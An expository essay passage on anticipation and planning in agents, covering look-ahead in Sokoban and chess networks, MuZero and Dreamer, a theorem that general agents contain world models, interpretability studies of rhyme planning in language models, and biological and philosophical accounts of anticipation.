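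The weights in the second step encode the fact that a Sokoban box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned model of how the game changes. Before anything moves, the process starts from a box and produces the positions the box would pass through. It can also start from a target that has no box yet. This is state anticipation, and it comes close to a runnable model, though a narrow one. The network extends routes for boxes, but nobody has shown that it can work out a whole future board or start from a board other than the current one.

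Whether this counts as search is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The 2025 study did find competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. The choice depends largely on which route connects first, so the network usually picks a shorter route, which takes fewer ticks to complete. It does not seem to store a route's length as a number. So the network compares routes, but more crudely than a planner that adds up the reward for each.

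### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs of look-ahead in a much larger network. They studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines the network with a search through possible moves. Without the search, the network chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

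Leela's network learned from search as well as from reward. During training, the engine plays against itself, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. This is very close to the case Guez and colleagues had raised when they asked whether a network trained to imitate a planner should count as planning.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one best line, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The network keeps a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network then gave the right move a much lower probability, the original numbers for that square must have held important information.

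In the tenth layer, copying the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to 37 per cent.

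The researchers also found a component that carries information from the later landing square back to the first one. For each position, it has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight linking those two squares to zero did more damage than setting all the others to zero. A probe could read the player's next move from the network with 92 per cent accuracy.

The evidence comes from puzzles chosen as likely to need look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the line, though the probe for the seventh was not very accurate. Cruz also found that the network considers more than one line. Disrupting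 the squares in one line often made it choose the other.

Look-ahead of this kind does not guarantee the right move, because a general preference in the later layers can override it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, including the influence of the later landing square. But the later layers increasingly favoured cautious moves, and when steered against this preference, the network played the winning move in 71.7 per cent of cases.

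### Agents built with a model

Nobody gave the Sokoban network a model of the game, but other agents have one by design. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that some run the model when choosing an action, while others use it beforehand to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, simulates at the moment of choice. It learns three functions, which *TransZero* (2025) and *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) both describe. One turns the observations so far into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and an action and returns the next state and a predicted reward. A third takes a state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the value. Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined states. From each state it follows the action with the highest

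Q(a) + c P(a) √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

where Q(a) is the average value found after action a so far, P(a) is the probability from the third function, n(a) is how often the search has tried a, N is the total number of tries and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1.25. After nine tries, action A has a probability of 0.8, eight tries and an average value of 0.5, while B has 0.2, one try and 0.6. The scores are 0.83 and 0.98, so the search tries B next. When it reaches a state it has not yet explored, it adds an imagined next state and uses the new estimate to update the values along the route. After a fixed number of simulations, MuZero makes a move according to how often the search chose each one.

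MuZero is trained to predict value, reward and action choice, and its internal states do not have to match future boards. The content of its model's predictions is therefore payoffs. But the model also returns a next state, so it can be run forward, unlike the stored values in the rat's maze.

The line of agents called Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its model mostly before the choice. It learns from real experience how an internal state changes, then trains its policy on imagined sequences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for the value at each imagined step:

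V(t) = r(t) + γ [ (1 − λ) v(t+1) + λ V(t+1) ]

where r is the predicted reward, v is the agent's current estimate of a state's value and λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, this is the model-free rule from the maze applied to an imagined step. If λ is 1, the target adds up the rewards of the whole imagined sequence and uses the estimate only at its end. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that errors in the model accumulate over such sequences and can mislead the policy.

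When Dreamer acts, it updates its estimate of the present state from the new observation, and its policy picks an action without simulating the alternatives. Dreamer resembles the Dyna rat that practised overnight. If a reward lost its value, MuZero could respond at its next search once its predictions of reward and value had changed, whereas Dreamer's policy would need more imagined practice.

Later systems follow both designs. *TransZero* changes MuZero so that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can expand many parts of the search tree in parallel. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* replaces the single internal state with a separate state for each object. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses a similar search for each action while an agent collects experience on many tasks.

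*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses the same kind of model to plan in Flappy Bird and to train a policy on imagined play in the Atari game Boxing. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that proposes actions and generates pictures of their results. It can extend an imagined sequence or compare alternatives before it acts. After training on Sokoban examples with two boxes, it could also solve levels with four.

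| System | Model it has by design | What runs at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | None | Three ticks that extend and revise routes, or more if it waits |
| Leela's network without search | None | One pass through 15 layers, with some look-ahead |
| MuZero | Learned | A search through imagined states |
| Dreamer | Learned, used to train the policy | An update of the present state, then the policy |
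| Agima | Learned, in the same network as the policy | Imagined actions and the pictures that would follow |

### A theorem about capable agents

The Sokoban result raises the question of whether any sufficiently capable agent must learn a model, whatever its design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need one, because the world can serve as its own model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent good at a wide enough range of goals must contain one, in a particular sense. The proof assumes the following:

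- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state. It receives a goal and chooses actions for that goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also offer a choice between such sequences.
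- For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. A δ of 0.2 means at least 80 per cent as often.

The proof needs no information about the agent's internal workings. An observer works out the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′ by giving the agent a series of goals:

1. The observer asks the agent to go to s, take action a, see where it ends up and return to s, and to do this n times.
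2. The agent may satisfy the goal in one of two ways. Either s′ must follow at most r times, or it must follow more than r times. The agent has to commit itself to one of them.
3. The observer repeats the question with r running from 0 to n and notes where the agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

Suppose P is 0.3 and the number of trials, n, is 10. At r = 2, "more than 2" has a 62 per cent chance and "at most 2" has a 38 per cent chance, so the best agent commits to "more than 2". At r = 3, "at most 3" has a 65 per cent chance, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch at 3 can infer that P lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 trials, the agent switches at 30, which narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306.

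An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With 10 trials and a δ of 0.5, it could choose either option at r = 2 and r = 3, since the worse one is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the observer's estimate P̂ is at most

| P̂ − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ( (n − 1)(1 − δ) ) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 0.23 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. For the same P, an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one has a bound of 0.06 when n is 1,001. Success over long sequences of subgoals therefore shows that an agent has an accurate model, even if it often fails. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.2, the error could be as large as 0.005, five times P.

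An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't have to contain such a model. It needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing useful about the exact probabilities.

They tried a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. Even so, the average error was low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state.

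### A model that an observer can extract

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that any agent able to generalise across enough tasks "must have learned a world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions the related view that any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains a model. Whether this is right depends on what "contains" means. Richens and colleagues show that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices, but they state that this doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan.

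Two agents could make the same choice for every goal and history even if one simulates the environment and the other looks up each choice in an enormous table. The observer's procedure depends only on the choices, so it extracts the same runnable model from both, although the second agent has no process that takes a state and produces the next one.

One objection is that no real agent could store the table. In an environment with 20 states, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, ways to list ten states to visit in order. A compact agent has to compute its choices, and a model would be an efficient way to do so, which makes an internal model more likely. But the theorem does not take an agent's size into account. A compact agent could instead store an estimate of success for each combination of state, action and goal in a network that generalises between them, which would be payoff anticipation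 for many payoffs at once.

An agent could in principle turn the extracted model into a runnable one by testing its own policy. It would have to give the policy imagined histories and goals, note where the choice switched, and use the resulting probabilities to predict the next state. The theorem guarantees that these probabilities would be accurate enough, but not that the agent has any means of running the tests.

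*E. coli* shows a weaker version of the same gap. A microbiologist can infer from the cell's response to lactose that maltose often follows lactose in the gut, but the cell cannot make this inference.

A network can also find good moves that it doesn't play. Earlier layers of Leela's network found thousands of winning lines that its final moves did not follow, so an observer who saw only those moves would conclude that the network had missed them. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may have learned a model and still perform too badly for their procedure to recover the model, for example because the agent plans poorly.

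The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban network, because the network pursues one fixed goal and its environment breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. Once a box is in a corner, for example, the agent cannot get it back out. The evidence that the network has part of a runnable model comes entirely from the probes, the interventions and the weights.

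## Language models that prepare for words not yet written

The Sokoban network was rewarded for solving whole levels, so it is clear why its training would favour look-ahead. In basic training, a language model is scored only on how well it predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. To write, the model picks a word from its prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again. Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, so some of their preparation can be read in the text, but preparation inside the network is harder to find.

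### How an error on a later word changes earlier computation

Most language models are transformers. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a list of numbers, called a state, for each token in each layer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token use the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. The state from the last layer at each token gives a probability for every possible next token. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the token that actually comes next, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum of these errors.

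The prediction at token 50 reads states that the network computed at token 10, so an error at token 50 is partly due to what happened at token 10. Training therefore also pushes the computation at token 10 towards whatever would have helped at token 50. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the total signal as

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

where θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at token i, and ℓⱼ is the error of the prediction made at token j. In a text of 64 tokens, 64 of these terms concern the present prediction (j = i). The other 2,016 link a computation to a later error.

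These later terms could matter a lot or very little. According to the *pre-caching* hypothesis, the network computes some things only because they will be useful later. For example, after reading that somebody was born in Warsaw, it might compute that the country is Poland, although the next token is only a comma. According to the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. The network might compute that Warsaw is a city because that makes a comma likely, and use the same fact three sentences later.

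### Blocking the later errors

Wu and colleagues tested this with *myopic training*, which leaves out the 2,016 later terms. The network can still use its earlier states, but training doesn't shape those states for later use. If breadcrumbs are enough, a network trained this way should do as well as an ordinary one.

The first experiment used a task that needs pre-caching. Each position holds a random number x. Usually the network only has to return x, but with probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. Computing ten sines at once is too much for a network with two layers, so it does better to compute each sine as the number comes in. With p at 0.01, there is a 90 per cent chance that a particular sine is never needed. The ordinary network computed them anyway and had an error of 0.096. The blocked network's error was 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26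 of a network that always answers zero.

On ordinary text the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, both ways. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means typical probabilities of 3.8 and 3.3 per cent for the correct token. A version that could not read earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, which means a probability of about 0.5 per cent. So the myopically trained model still got most of the benefit of the earlier text, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts.

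Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million weights up. These models had already had ordinary training, so the gap shows what they lost in further training without the later terms. It may understate the loss from training without those terms from the start. The largest of these models is also very small by 2026 standards.

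### Preparation that concerns the past

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that tiny models trained on children's stories had an average error of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is six times the one for GPT-2, which doesn't fit a simple rule that only large models pre-cache.

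Another of their experiments suggests why blocking can be so harmful. The network had to find which token had most often followed the token "A" earlier in a sequence. A transformer can do this by first recording at each token which token came before it, then collecting the tokens recorded as following "A". The record doesn't help predict the next token at the position where the network makes it, so myopic training doesn't reward making it, and the blocked networks could not learn the task. This is pre-caching, but the network stores a fact about the past in a convenient form and doesn't need to predict any later word.

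Rofin and colleagues also point out a third route, which involves neither hypothesis directly. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so if a computation is useful at one token, training strengthens it everywhere, including at tokens where it has no immediate use.

They then examined Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, by removing one *feature* at a time. A feature is a pattern in the network's state that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They compared each removal's effect on the next token with its effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected later tokens were often related to computer code and other formal text. But a simple predictor trained to read upcoming tokens from the network's state relied less on these features than on those that helped with the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.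 It is good evidence about average text and distances of up to five tokens, but a model could still prepare a particular word when a task requires it.

### A rhyme word in place before the line begins

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A language model could write the second line without regard to the rhyme and pick a fitting word at the end, or it could choose the word first and write the line to lead up to it.

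Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, where they work. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it got there, they trained a stand-in for parts of the network, made of 30 million features. They had expected to find improvisation. Instead, the tracing suggested this sequence:

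1. At the "it" that ends the first line, features for its sound become active.
2. At the line break, before the second line has begun, these activate features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Within the line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
4. At the end of the line, they promote "rabbit" itself.

The stand-in only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the sequence by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as the ending. When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model tended to end the line with "green". The same change at any other token did not affect the last word.

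The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with a silver moon and its "gentle light", and without an added word the model ended the second line in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the added word overrode the rhyme.

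This is strong evidence that the model can write towards a word represented at the line break. How often it does so unprompted is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead in the other poems or whether their features had missed the plan. They also chose to publish cases where the tracing worked, as it did for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

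Another Anthropic team, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), repeated the experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the state from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

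This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can contain false details, so the edit is better evidence. But the edit is still a little ambiguous. It replaced the carrots along with the rabbit, so it may have made the model write about mice in general, with "mouse" as the natural last word.

### Looking back at the rhyme

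Results from open models, whose weights anyone can download, are more mixed. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted this as planning only if a feature at an earlier token represented the later word, and suppressing that feature changed the next token, some of the text in between and the later word. No feature met both conditions. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when cues from the sound and from the idea of having to grab something together selected the word.

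Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. They first used linear probes like those in the Sokoban studies to predict the rhyme word from the state at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared. In the largest model of each family, the probe did much better with this state than with the state one token later. On general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency, so the information about the rhyme was specific to the task.

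To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took states from a run whose first line ended in another word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and copied them into the original run. They copied the states in all layers, at either the rhyme word or the line break, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word.

| Model | New rhyme after a change at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
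|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-weight Gemma used the rhyme information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. These heads copied the rhyme from the line's last word to the break. The other models also held the information at the break, but they relied on the rhyme word instead. The comparison used only five pairs of first lines, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. Size alone cannot explain them, because the Llama model is more than twice as big as this Gemma and did not use the information at the break.

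Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights and call implicit planning universal. They use "implicit" to mean that the plan is inside the network and not in its output, which is different from the sense in the classification of anticipation. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they computed

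s = 1.5 × ( mean state for lines with sound 2 − mean state for lines with sound 1 )

and added s to the state at one token of a first line with sound 1. Nearly all the models then produced the second sound about as often as they normally rhymed. To see whether the rest of the line had changed to suit it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second and asked the model to supply that word again. It chose the intended sound more often than chance would predict, so the words before it were already leading there.

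But in most models this worked only at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. A change there may do little more than make the network process "sick" as if it were "pain". This effect shows that the model uses the rhyme word, but not that it has chosen a word to write. Changing the state at the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. The Gemma 3 result agrees with Ma and Rui's.

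The two studies also agree that the models go back to the first line for the sound. In the smaller of those two Gemma models, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect in four couplets. These heads read the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly influenced the choice of words near the end of the second line. After the change, one line about a brick house ended with "enduring sun and rain" instead of "enduring every trick".

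*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end become active and cause the network to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme in the larger models. But the words these models then wrote before the rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. On some couplets, the models did have active features for a specific coming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". So most open models seem to prepare the last few words of a line, not the whole line.

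### Articles and code

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires less look-ahead, because the choice depends only on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger helped the models with 4 and 8 billion weights choose "an" in cases where they had failed to.

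The features for "accountant" work largely through other features that select "an", rather than favouring "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When the researchers strengthened the noun's features while holding all the others fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. This is what one would expect if the network uses the coming word to choose the present one. The smaller models also made errors such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction involved but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

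Nainani and colleagues found planning by their criteria in some programming tasks, even though the same model improvised its rhyme. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a 1 at the end of the instruction. A feature pointing to "1" was already active much earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the 1, and failed the test. In another task, the feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task's description. The network has hardly begun to process the problem there, so suppressing the feature could have disturbed how it processed the description.

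Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such planning is patchy because, in basic training, the model predicts each token of a text that somebody else has written. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", it still makes its next prediction from the correct "an" in the text. It never has to continue from its own mistake, so training puts less pressure on it to prepare. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself may create more pressure, because a bad early word then makes the rest harder. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this. Maar and colleagues found that models with further training to follow instructions scored higher on planning than their basic versions.

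### Which kind of anticipation

Pre-caching alone is implicit anticipation. Training has fitted a computation at one token to what usually comes later, much as evolution has led *E. coli* to turn on its maltose genes when it meets lactose, because maltose usually follows. The network can store the note "after A" for later use without representing the future need at that moment. Breadcrumbs involve even less preparation, since they help with later words only as a side effect.

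The "rabbit" features in Haiku represent a particular word that the model has not yet written, and changing them changes both that word and the words leading to it. This is explicit anticipation, specifically state anticipation, because the predicted end of the line guides the choice of earlier words. A model that keeps going back to the rhyme word "grab it" is a weaker case, because the past cue alone could explain what it writes. A model does anticipate explicitly when a feature for "night" makes it write "in the", or a feature for "accountant" makes it write "an".

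The other two kinds, sensory and payoff anticipation, fit less well. When a language model reads a text, it predicts the next token, so its output is sensory in content. But sensory anticipation also requires that the prediction help the network process the token when it arrives, and none of these experiments tested for that. They also did not look for payoff anticipation, which requires a stored estimate of reward.

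State anticipation does not require a runnable model. Working back from "rabbit" to "like" resembles an inverse model, which goes straight from a goal to an action. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began, so Haiku had two candidates, but the stronger one could have been selected without the network working out a line for either. In the Sokoban network, researchers could follow competing routes as they grew from square to square. The equivalent evidence for a couplet would be the middle words of both a "rabbit" line and a "habit" line, represented at the line break, along with a process that chooses between the two lines. These studies did not report such evidence.

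## Whether anticipation without a runnable model counts as foresight

Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent "rabbit" before it writes the line that ends with it, but nobody has shown that it works out the line beforehand. Gut bacteria prepare for maltose without representing it. Some researchers would count both as looking ahead, while others require a system that can try out actions internally. "Foresight" can also refer to foresight studies, a field in which people examine possible futures for organisations and societies. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction to Rosen's theory, calls the theory the conceptual basis for that field. The dispute here is about whether the organism or machine itself looks ahead.

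### The organisation as the model

Rosen gives the most generous answer. One of his examples is the many simple organisms that move towards darkness. Darkness by itself neither helps nor harms them, but dark places are often damp, and predators that hunt by sight do badly there. For Rosen, the relation between darkness and these advantages is a model, through which the organism predicts that it will be better off in the dark. The organism need not be conscious of any of this.

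Maggots show how little such a model may contain. A maggot crawling away from light swings its head from side to side and turns towards the darker side. Experimenters can trick it by switching an overhead lamp on when its head swings one way and off when it swings the other. The maggot then crawls towards the "dark" side, although that side is no darker or damper than the other. The trick is evidence that the maggot compares two light levels, but not that it represents damp. Darkness and damp were linked in the places where its ancestors lived.

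Some plants use darkness too. Seedlings of the tropical vine *Monstera gigantea* sprout on the ground and need a tree to climb. Strong and Ray (1975), in *Host Tree Location Behavior of a Tropical Vine (Monstera gigantea) by Skototropism*, found that they grow straight towards the darkest part of the horizon, where in nature there is usually a tree. The seedling adjusts its growth to a tree it hasn't touched. But the tree itself causes the darkness, so one could equally say that the seedling detects the tree from a distance.

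Sims (2022), in *Many Paths to Anticipatory Behavior*, explains more exactly how an organism's organisation could amount to a model. Suppose that event A regularly comes before event B. The organism contains a model of this sequence under the following conditions:

1. Event A brings about an internal state, a.
2. State a leads to another internal state, b, which corresponds to event B.
3. The internal step from a to b takes less time than the outside step from A to B.

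The organism then reaches state b before B arrives and can prepare for it. Sims imagines a microbe in which A switches on one gene product and B switches on another. A mutation lets the first product switch on the second. The second product speeds up its own production, so the cell has plenty of it by the time B arrives.

The response of *E. coli* to lactose fits this description well, with lactose as A, maltose as B, and the proteins for using maltose as b. Rosen's condition for a predictive model also roughly holds, because the cell makes these proteins whether it is exposed to maltose or only to lactose, though it makes fewer after lactose.

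Sims therefore calls the choice between an internal model and anticipation embedded in an organism's organisation a "false dichotomy", since an internal model is a way of being organised. This seems right. The model in the Sokoban network is likewise a pattern in the weights of the whole network rather than a separate part.

In *E. coli*, the internal state that signals maltose is also the preparation for it, so the cell can't have the signal without spending energy on the proteins, or use it for anything else. By contrast, a rat that represents the food behind a lever can press the lever when hungry and leave it alone after the food has made it ill. Sims sets aside the question of whether anticipatory behaviour in simple organisms is cognition. He also argues that anticipatory models should be common, because an organism that only corrected errors after the event would not live long. That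 is plausible for models in his broad sense, but a well-fitted reaction can prepare an organism just as early, so the argument does not show that models in any narrower sense are common.

Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *Anticipation, memory, and top-down causation in living systems*, identifies the model with the organism's memory. For example, *E. coli* swims towards food by comparing the present concentration of a substance with a recent one, which it records as chemical tags on its receptors. Dodig-Crnkovic says the cell follows an anticipated trend. But the cell compares the present only with the past, which helps because a concentration that has been rising often keeps rising.

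Her claim that anticipation depends on memory also conflicts with the reading of Rosen in *The many aspects of anticipation*, which states that if Rosen is correct, anticipation does not necessarily depend on earlier memories. The maze robot with a soldered link from the light to a left turn supports this reading, because it turns correctly on its first day, with no past of its own to remember. One could call the engineer's design a kind of memory, but then "memory" would be as broad as Rosen's "model".

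### Anticipation as a channel

Riegler disagrees with Rosen's definition. He holds that anticipation comes from *canalisation*, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington, and does not rely on an internal model. Waddington compared a developing embryo to a ball rolling down through branching valleys. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a change at a fork sends it down another valley. In fruit flies, for instance, altering one control gene can make legs grow where antennae should be.

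Riegler compares behaviour to a water slide. Someone at the top may choose among three chutes, but after that the chute determines the route. Likewise, once a situation triggers a *schema*, which consists of a set of conditions and a sequence of actions, the schema determines the behaviour. Riegler leaves expected results out of schemata because, when one fails to occur, working out which part of the situation was responsible takes a great deal of computation.

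Snakes are his best example. A snake strikes at prey by sight, finds the struck animal by smell, and then finds its head by touch. A python holding prey in its coils still searches all around for it by smell, although its muscles must carry information about where the prey is. Each sense triggers one step, and the snake doesn't use information from that sense for any other step.

The account works less well for another of Riegler's examples, a dog chasing a hare. When the hare vanishes behind a bush, the dog runs to where it should come out, judging from the hare's last direction and speed. A hare that keeps running at speed v will be a distance vΔ further on after a time Δ. A dog that can find the right place for hares at different speeds and bushes of different sizes is calculating a future position, or doing something equivalent. Riegler points out that the dog will fail if the hare escapes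 through a tunnel, but this shows only that its prediction can be wrong.

Riegler has two further arguments against internal models:

- **Habit.** People who had learned to measure out water with a particular sequence of three jugs kept using that sequence when a much simpler one would have done. Riegler says that people with an internal model could easily have consulted it for a better solution. But using a model takes effort, and people may simply not bother. Overtrained rats also keep pressing a lever for food that they no longer want, although less-trained rats act on what the food is worth.
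- **The frame problem.** An action has countless implications, and a planner that works through them all never gets round to acting. Deciding which of them are relevant takes computation too. Riegler concluded in 2001 that an inner model of the world on which to try out actions "can't possibly exist". The difficulty was real for programs that stored the world as a list of facts. MuZero avoids it, because it learned a model that predicts only rewards, values and likely actions, and it plans with that model successfully.

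Riegler is right that something has to narrow the options. Ten decisions with 100 possible actions each give 10^20 sequences, and no system can try them all. But narrowing the options does not replace a model. MuZero uses learned probabilities to guide its search, and it also has a model.

### From "unconscious" to "without a model"

Riegler's later paper *Whose Anticipations?* extends canalisation to every kind of anticipation, using experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. Libet asked people to bend a finger or an arm whenever they felt like it. They watched a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds and noted its position when they decided to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. On average, it began 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported deciding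 only 200 milliseconds before it. The brain had therefore begun to prepare about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of a decision.

Riegler concludes that the conscious mind does not produce anticipations, so the "decision-maker" in Butz's account of state anticipation is not conscious. On this view, all other kinds of anticipation are rooted in implicit anticipation, and canalisation applies to explicit anticipation too.

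The argument goes wrong at this last step. Libet measured when a person becomes aware of a decision, but Butz classifies systems by whether they represent something in the future, with or without awareness. To show that explicit anticipation is really implicit in Butz's sense, Riegler would have to show that the unconscious process contains no prediction, which Libet's experiment doesn't test.

The confusion is easy to fall into because other writers do define the terms by awareness. *The many aspects of anticipation* calls an anticipation explicit if the system is aware of it and implicit if it works below the threshold of consciousness. Riegler's conclusion follows more easily from those definitions, but it then concerns consciousness rather than models.

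Libet's task is also a poor test of anticipation, because people had no outcome to weigh and no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Riegler acknowledges that critics dispute Libet's conclusions, but replies that even a critic such as Gilberto Gomes accepts that voluntary acts begin unconsciously, and that his own argument needs nothing more. That may be so, but showing that an act begins unconsciously does not show that it begins without a model.

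Riegler's own account of unconscious processing even seems to include something like a model. He borrows from the biologist Sverre Sjölander the idea of an inner "trial stage" on which an animal puts together possible futures. Riegler suggests that unconscious processes assemble these possibilities and that consciousness then selects among them or vetoes one. A system that assembles several possible actions before choosing is doing more than following a fixed path.

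Implicit anticipation more plausibly came first in evolution, since bacteria have it. The order is often reversed in learning a skill. Riegler cites the neuroscientist Gerhard Roth, who holds that slow, flexible processing deals with a new problem until practice turns the solution into a routine. The rats likewise began by acting on the value of food and ended with a habit. *The many aspects of anticipation* also raises the possibility that the two forms depend on entirely different systems, in which case neither would have developed from the other.

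Riegler's claim is true in the limited sense that each step of a runnable model is itself a fitted response. MuZero's network turns a state and an action into a next state much as the maze robot responds to a light by turning left. But by chaining these steps, MuZero can compare moves by their distant results, which no single step can do.

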